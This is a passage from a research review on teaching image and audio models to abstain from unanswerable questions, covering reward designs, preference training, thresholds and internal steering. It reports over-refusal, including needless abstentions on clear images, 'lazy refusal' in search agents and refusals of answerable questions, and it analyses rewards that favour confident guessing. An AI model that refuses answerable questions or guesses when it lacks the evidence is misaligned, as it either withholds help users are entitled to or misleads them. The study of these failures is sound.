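A wrong answer to an answerable question therefore scores higher than a refusal, which reverses the usual ranking. The designer question has an answer, so a model trained with this reward would learn to guess a name. That may be reasonable for mathematics, where Liang and colleagues mostly want the model to notice a missing condition and not give up on a hard problem, but it would be a poor way to teach a model the limits of its knowledge.

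The same problem can arise with images. *CARGO-VL* (2026) trains a model under four conditions. In one, the model should abstain, and only abstaining earns points. In the other three, it should answer, and a refusal earns nothing, but a wrong answer still earns 1.8 of a possible 2.8 points if it draws on the right source. A model that is unsure about an answerable question therefore scores best by guessing.

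### Rewards for models that see images

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) scores the model's perception and judgement separately. The model first describes the image, then judges whether the description supports a definite response, and then replies. If the model is asked who designed a bridge and the plaque on it is too small to read, the model should note this in its description and judge that the description isn't enough to name the designer. A reward for the final reply alone can't distinguish a model that misread the plaque from one that saw it was illegible and guessed anyway.

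Reddy and colleagues trained a small reward model to supply the scores, using 3,000 examples of such reasoning. Half of the examples had a deliberate fault in one stage. They then trained Qwen 3.5 2B, first with SFT on 1,000 examples to teach the format, then with GRPO on another 2,500. A matched control used the same examples and the same kind of reward model, but scored only the outcome.

The questions differ from ordinary VQA. A typical ambiguous image shows something that could be harmless or dangerous, such as unlabelled capsules, and the user asks for advice about it. The model should decline because the image is unclear. This kind of refusal falls between abstention and safety refusal. None of the test questions resemble the designer question.

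GPT-5.4 graded the replies to 931 ambiguous images under two different sets of instructions. The last column gives needless abstentions on clear, safe images.

| Model and reward | Ambiguous: abstained, first grading | Ambiguous: abstained, second grading | Clear and safe: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, none | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, outcome only | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
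| Qwen 3.5 2B, each stage | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, none | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, outcome only | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, each stage | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Scoring each stage led to the most abstentions on ambiguous images under both gradings, and for Qwen it also caused less than half as many needless abstentions as the outcome reward. The size of the benefit is unclear. The untrained Gemma model abstained on 59.0% of the images by one grading and 12.1% by the other, and the outcome reward helped under one grading but not the other. GPT-5.4 also helped choose which images counted as ambiguous, and no human checked the labels.

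The training of Ding and colleagues replaces the fixed penalty with one that grows with the model's stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1, and the reward then subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer given with full confidence therefore loses 1 point, and one given with a confidence of 0.2 loses only 0.04. A model that is right with probability $p$ and honestly states $p$ earns on average

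$$
p - p(1-p) = p^2
$$

Under these terms alone, answering never scores lower than not answering, so the pressure to refuse has to come from the separate abstention reward. The confidence term matters for calibration. On the hardest part of POPE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.085 with the full method and 0.272 with GRPO without this term. The 0.272 gap is larger than those Ding and colleagues report for HA-DPO and RLHF-V, though the doubts about those figures also apply here. Replacing ranked pairs with numerical scores doesn't make a model more cautious if the scores reward only correct answers.

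*Knowing What Not to Answer* reports a broader but less detailed result. Training small image models with SFT and then GRPO made them better at refusing, correcting a false premise or abstaining, as the question required, and they largely kept their performance on answerable questions.

Jian, Wu and colleagues use a different method in *To answer or not to answer?*, presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. According to Zhang, a grader model scores each reply against criteria written for that question. Such criteria could in principle penalize some errors more than others, which a single $\lambda$ can't do. But needing them also makes the method hard to transfer. Zhang implemented the reward but didn't run it, because his training questions had no such criteria and no matching grader.

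#### Leaving the decision to a threshold

Two papers from November 2026 are relevant to multimodal abstention, but neither trains a multimodal model to refuse by reinforcement learning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence and leaves users to discard answers below some confidence level. It mentions visual assistance for blind people as a possible use, but trains on mathematics and questions about Wikipedia text.

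The reward compares answers to different questions. During training, the method pools recent answers, sorts them by stated confidence and finds the cut-off that keeps the most answers while limiting errors among them to, say, 5%. Correct answers are rewarded if they fall above the cut-off, and wrong answers if they fall below it. Repeating the calculation for several error limits encourages the model to state a range of confidence levels instead of always 0 or 1.

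After training on mathematics, the model could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 0.8% for an earlier method that scores each confidence separately. Accuracy was 73.1% with both methods. On other subjects, the share rose from 4.9% to 15.9%, but accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. These shares also depend on a cut-off chosen using the graded test answers, so a user who has to set it beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

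The other paper, Zhang's, adds a classifier to a frozen model and uses no reinforcement learning. With a threshold that allows no correct answers to be lost on the calibration questions, the system abstains on 61.9% of the unanswerable test items and loses none of the model's correct answers. Allowing a 1% loss raises the abstention rate to 82.9% but loses 70 correct answers. On a new set of science diagrams, with the 0.5% setting, the system abstained on 66.1% of unanswerable items and again lost no correct answers. Refusal SFT abstained on 71.0% of them, lost four correct answers and gained five, so its disadvantage almost disappeared.

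### Preference pairs and rewards compared

A preference dataset needs two written replies for each question, but training can reuse them. Training with rewards needs only a way to grade whatever the model produces, so the grades always describe the current model, but it takes many more replies. Ding and colleagues used about 100,000 prompts with eight replies each, or 800,000 replies for one pass, while labelling the 20,000 training questions of Visual-Idk took 200,000 replies.

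As in evaluation, a grader that rejects correct paraphrases does more harm when the penalty is large. If the grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is always right scores 0.8 on average at $\lambda = 1$ but 0 at $\lambda = 9$, the same as refusing, so training would not favor answering over refusing. In a preference dataset, the same mistake can put a question in the wrong group, but the harm doesn't grow with the penalty.

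A model can earn the reward for refusing only if it sometimes refuses during training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that with a standard instruction about abstaining, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 0.5% of image questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 2.2% and GPT-5 on 3.0%. At a rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight replies would contain a refusal. At a rate of one in a million, the 800,000 replies in Ding and colleagues' training would contain fewer than one refusal on average.

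A stronger instruction raised the three rates to between 9% and 23%, so the prompt can provide some of the missing refusals. Reinforced Hesitation relies on this by adding an instruction about abstaining to every training prompt. Liang and colleagues instead begin with SFT on written examples. Preference pairs avoid the problem at the start because the data already contains the refusal, but a refusal that the model very rarely produces may stay rare after DPO.

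Earlier training also affects the starting point, though not always in the same direction. *Honesty over Accuracy* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning for correct answers made text models worse at abstaining. *VirtueBench* (2026) found that most reasoning-trained models were better than their ordinary counterparts at refusing unanswerable questions about long videos. But their refusals became less accurate when the prompt no longer asked for honesty, so the improvement depended partly on that instruction.

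**Control over caution.** The penalty makes the intended trade-off explicit, which no mix of pairs does. The trained model may not follow it, however, since the *TruthRL* models responded little to a changed reward. Reinforced Hesitation produced models with clearly different levels of caution, but each needed a separate training run. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt adjusted only weakly. For a user whose tolerance for errors varies, current evidence better supports a threshold outside the model.

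Rewards can cause over-refusal as easily as preference pairs can. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes "lazy refusal" in search agents, which arises because refusing is much less work than a search with several steps. Its accuracy-based refusal reward is partly meant to counter this. Preference data can do the same with pairs that rank a correct answer above a refusal, which the builder can write even when the model has stopped answering. This is an advantage over GRPO, where a model that always refuses a question produces no correct answer to reward.

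To compare refusal pairs with a three-valued reward under equal conditions, researchers would train copies of one image model on the same questions, some copies with each method, and test them at the same share of questions answered. Ding and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues, and Zhang all trained multimodal models or added classifiers to them, but none of them ran this test. Ding and colleagues included preference-trained models in their comparison, but methods such as HA-DPO and RLHF-V use pairs that are meant to reduce hallucination and contain no refusals. Reddy and colleagues compared two rewards, and Zhang compared a classifier with SFT and other ways of adding abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues matched the starting model, the data and the share of questions answered, but they worked with text and included no method based on preference pairs.

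## Whether trained models recognise their limits or only refuse more often

After refusal training, a model that used to name a designer for every bridge may say "I don't know who designed it." It may now recognise that it lacks the name, or training may simply have made refusals more likely for every question. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | If the model recognises its limits | If it only refuses more often |
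|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | It mostly refuses questions it would get wrong | It also refuses many it would get right |
| Internal probabilities | Refusing becomes more probable mainly on unknown and unanswerable questions | Refusing becomes about equally more probable on all questions |
| Stated reasons | The reply names what is missing and stops there | The reason is generic or false, or an answer follows anyway |

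Both explanations can be partly true. A model may already have some sense of which questions it can't answer, and training may only lower the level of doubt at which it refuses. It would then refuse more unanswerable questions without getting better at recognising them.

### Refusals sorted by reason

Suresh and colleagues examined the reasons stated in refusals. They trained InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 examples with four methods, then tested them on 900 MoHoBench questions about 176 new images. Another model, Qwen3.5, labelled each reply as an attempted answer, a refusal based on evidence, a refusal based on safety, or a refusal with no clear reason. It also flagged mixed replies, which contain both refusal wording and a real attempt to answer, such as "The photograph doesn't show that bank, but there is probably a café on it."

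The table gives the results when the prompt contained no instruction about refusing.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: refused | InternVL3-2B: mixed | InternVL3-8B: refused | InternVL3-8B: mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: refused | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
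| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

Some mixed replies count as refusals and others as attempted answers. For InternVL3-2B after ORPO, the share of refusals without an answer attached could therefore be as low as 50.7%.

The effect of DPO ranged from 4.6 percentage points in InternVL3-8B to 54 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SimPO had little effect on any model, although Zhu, Duan and colleagues had reached 99.6% with it on the same Qwen model. Training settings may matter as much as the choice of loss.

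Training also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. Before training, each model gave no clear reason in about 30% to 38% of its refusals. After SFT, the three models gave no clear reason in only 3 of 2,456 refusals and cited the evidence in all the others. This could reflect better recognition of their limits or a stock reason learned in training. The evidence label covers missing details, false premises, ambiguous references and judgments that no image could settle, so a model could earn it without checking the image by repeating one reason that suits most MoHoBench questions.

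The mixed replies also cast doubt on whether the model recognises its limits, because a model that had recognised that the bank was outside the frame would have little basis for saying what stood on it. Some of these replies may still be sensible, clearly marked guesses.

### A weak control

To check for indiscriminate refusal, Suresh and colleagues asked each trained model to "Explain what is in the image" for all 176 images. No model ever refused, so the true refusal rate for this request is probably below 2%. Accuracy on 650 MMMU exam questions changed by at most 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

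These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but little else. Any image can be described, and the request to describe it always has the same wording, so it is easy to distinguish from a MoHoBench question. A model could pass this test and still refuse every short question about a detail.

A better control would ask answerable questions in the style of MoHoBench about the same images. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they have none. Over-refusal can be common even on ordinary questions. Ahmed and colleagues' model refused more than a fifth of questions shown with the right image.

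### The effect of instructions

If refusals depended only on the evidence, they wouldn't change with the wording of the prompt. Suresh and colleagues gave the untrained models one of two instructions. The evidence instruction was to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction was to refuse if the request "should not be answered", without mentioning the image. The table shows how often the models refused with each instruction placed before or after the question.

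| Model | No instruction | Evidence instruction, before | Evidence instruction, after | General instruction, before | General instruction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 55.3% | 47.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.0% |

InternVL3-2B refused more often with the general instruction than with the one about evidence. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals in the InternVL models and raised them in Qwen. The change in total refusals understates the effect of the move, because some replies switched from answering to refusing while others did the reverse. Across all the instructions tested, including one about safety, 14% to 24% of replies switched, even with the same image and question.

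*Knowing When Not to Answer* shows with its benchmark, MM-AQA, that instructions can still lead models to refuse the right questions. Part of the benchmark consists of exam questions from MMMU, some of which were made unanswerable by changing the image or the text. The standard prompt allowed models to abstain, and a stronger one also warned of consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Unanswerable: refused, standard prompt | Unanswerable: refused, stronger prompt | Answerable: correct, standard prompt | Answerable: correct, stronger prompt |
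|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

The published totals imply that, with the stronger prompt, Claude refused only about 5% of the answerable questions, GPT-5 about 11% and Qwen about 2%. These models could already distinguish many answerable questions from unanswerable ones but rarely acted on the distinction.

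A system can refuse more often without recognising its limits any better. When a second copy of Claude checked each answer under the standard prompt, the system refused 82.9% of the unanswerable questions. But its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38.2%, and the totals imply that it refused about half of those.

### A direction inside the model

Suresh and colleagues also changed refusals without training or instructions. They recorded each untrained model's internal activity $h$, a long list of numbers, for questions it refused and questions it answered. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, which they added to the activity while the model processed new questions:

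$$
v = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}
$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and prompt. A random direction of the same strength didn't reliably raise refusals, and neither did one built after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. The models still refused none of 704 requests to describe an image.

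The direction therefore has a specific effect on refusing. But it was built only from unanswerable questions, so it separates those a model refuses from those it attempts, and it may partly reflect how obvious the missing evidence is. It can't show that the model distinguishes questions about things outside the photo, such as the bank behind the photographer, from questions about things in plain view, such as the towers.

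### Transfer to new domains

One of Wang and colleagues' comparison models shows that a simple tendency to refuse doesn't always spread to every kind of question, though one would expect it to. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse only unanswerable questions and used the correct answer as the target for all others, including those the model didn't know.

On BeyondVisQA's unanswerable questions, the refusal rate rose from 25.5% to 56.0%. On MMMU, the model refused only 1.7% of questions and got about 64% wrong. It had learned to refuse one kind of question without becoming generally cautious. But it hadn't learned to recognise questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, which isn't surprising because it was trained to answer them.

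Song and colleagues tested whether refusals learned on Visual-Idk carry over to ScienceQA. They relabelled the ScienceQA questions as known or unknown by repeated sampling and chose equal numbers of each. They prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B to say "I don't know" when necessary and gave it two examples. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Training on Visual-Idk | Correct | Justified refusals | Truthful rate |
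|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| SFT | 24.0 | 35.5 | 59.5 |
| DPO | 33.9 | 26.2 | 60.1 |
| CPO | 26.8 | 35.8 | 62.6 |
| ORPO | 28.1 | 35.7 | 63.8 |

These results suggest that the trained model at least partly recognises its limits, rather than only refusing more often. Unknown questions that the untrained model tried to answer made up 24.2% of the test, and ORPO reduced this share by 9.9 points, or 41%. If ORPO had removed correct answers at the same rate, they would have fallen by about 12 points, but they fell by only 2.2. The comparison is approximate because training can also add correct answers, as the DPO result shows.

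The other two transfer tests are much less informative. One uses unanswerable questions about VizWiz photographs, and the other uses PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Song and colleagues count only refusals as successes on both, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. The PMC-VQA questions do have answers, but a correct answer would count as a failure.

On VizWiz, the SFT model refused 95.6% of questions, but the untrained model already refused about 84% when prompted to. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 9.0% of unanswerable VizWiz questions without such a prompt. The prompt therefore probably caused most of the refusals in the Visual-Idk test. CA-DPO raised the refusal rate without a prompt to 70.0%, so that model learned to refuse without being told to.

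#### Between kinds of audio

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct on one kind of audio (environmental sounds, music or speech) and tested it on another. The awareness of reliability carried over between kinds, so they call it a "meta ability". The table gives their cross-validated results, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Test audio | Correct: before | Correct: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after |
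|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 61.0% | 61.7% | 39.0% | 28.2% |
| Music | 55.1% | 51.4% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| Speech | 50.8% | 47.9% | 49.3% | 38.1% |

The number of wrong answers fell by 23% to 35%, while the number of correct answers fell by at most 7%. Random refusals would have reduced both by the same proportion. The model therefore refused selectively on audio unlike its training examples, although all the questions came from the same multiple-choice benchmark.

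Instructing the model to say "I don't know", without any training, worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Over all three kinds of audio, the instructed model gave 52.1% correct and 32.9% wrong answers, compared with 53.7% and 31.9% after fine-tuning. The model may already have had much of this ability, in which case there was less for fine-tuning to transfer than the term "meta ability" suggests.

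### Internal probabilities and probes

For images, Wang and colleagues found that their trained models refused more often as the original model's sampled accuracy fell, both on questions like those in training and on A-OKVQA, which was not in the training data. A uniform tendency to refuse would not produce this pattern.

But the pattern could also arise if the model learned which topics or types of question tend to be hard. A stricter test would keep the wording fixed. The model would have to answer "Who designed this bridge?" for a bridge whose designer it knows and refuse the same question for one whose designer it doesn't.

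Song and colleagues directly measured the probability of refusing. They made the model produce "I don't know" for known and unknown questions, before and after training with ORPO, and recorded the average log-probability per token.

| Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 | +0.17 |

If the refusal is five tokens long, these changes make it about 1.8 times as probable on known questions and 2.3 times as probable on unknown ones. The increase on known questions was about 70% as large as the increase on unknown ones, so most of the change is a general shift towards refusing.

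Training widened the gap by only 0.05, from 0.08 to 0.13. Song and colleagues take the final gap as proof that the model recognises its limits. The increase is some evidence of better recognition, but the averages have no error margins and could hide larger changes on a few questions.

#### What classifiers can find

A model's internal activity might differ between unknown and unanswerable questions even when its replies are similar. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activity at the first token of its reply, using 2,000 questions of both kinds that the model rarely or never got right, then tested it on 200 more. They report that it separated the two kinds with high accuracy, although the difference didn't appear in the model's refusals.

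This doesn't show that the model knows when to refuse, because refusal was the right response to every question in the test. The classifier may also have used differences in style, because the unknown questions came from existing VQA datasets, while GPT-4o wrote many of the unanswerable ones.

Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tried to separate answerable from unanswerable questions among 10,000 items from UNK-VQA. They used InstructBLIP, an older multimodal model, without changing its weights. They measured each signal by AUROC, the chance that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

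| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Match between image and question, scored by CLIP | 0.543 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.539 |
| Classifier on the model's encoding of the image | 0.521 |
| Drop in the answer's probability when the relevant part of the image is hidden | 0.500 |

A small neural network trained on such signals reached 0.77 on its training questions but only about 0.51 on new ones.

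The last row of the table shows that a model can use the image without having enough evidence to answer. Hiding the relevant part of the image lowered the answer's probability by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random area of the same size, but the drop was similar for answerable and unanswerable questions. A model asked which of the bridge's towers was finished first may use the parts of the image showing both towers and still lack the information to answer. The test was imperfect because Kim and colleagues could locate a relevant part in only 54.7% of the test images and counted the rest as showing no drop.

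The two studies don't contradict each other, since their classifiers had to separate different kinds of question. He and Chen also found that UNK-VQA contains few surface cues, so a classifier can't rely much on them to reach high accuracy. However, nobody had trained InstructBLIP to refuse, so refusal training might still strengthen its weak signals.

### Strengthening features linked to abstention

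In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed LLaVA-1.6's internal activity to make it abstain more selectively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On a set of questions built for the purpose, they found some features more active when the model correctly abstained and others more active when it correctly answered.

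On new questions, they strengthened three features of the first kind and weakened three of the second. They made the change larger when the abstention features were already active, to protect answers to ordinary questions. The table shows the results on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Answerable: correct, before | Answerable: correct, after | Unanswerable: refused, before | Unanswerable: refused, after |
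|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 78.8% | 77.9% | 65.3% | 77.4% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | 76.3% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% |
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 81.1% | 80.4% | 32.3% | 40.9% |

On UNK-VQA, the method stopped about 26% of the answers to unanswerable questions but also lost 16% of the correct answers, so it was only moderately selective. A simpler version without the autoencoder did almost as well. When instructed to abstain, the model was far less selective than with either method, refusing 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answering only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly.

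The method looks much more selective on MM-UPD. When the answer options were unrelated, it stopped 35% of the answers to unanswerable questions and lost only about 1% of the correct ones. But unlike UNK-VQA, MM-UPD contains strong surface cues, and the features may respond partly to these. The questions used to find the features also included mismatched images and missing options, so the tests weren't entirely new to the method.

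The method stopped the smallest share of wrong attempts, only 13%, when the correct option was missing. Withholding the model's least probable answers worked better in that case. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention across different kinds of unanswerable question. Results also varied by kind in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, where models tended to abstain when the evidence was absent but tried to make sense of it when it was degraded or contradictory.
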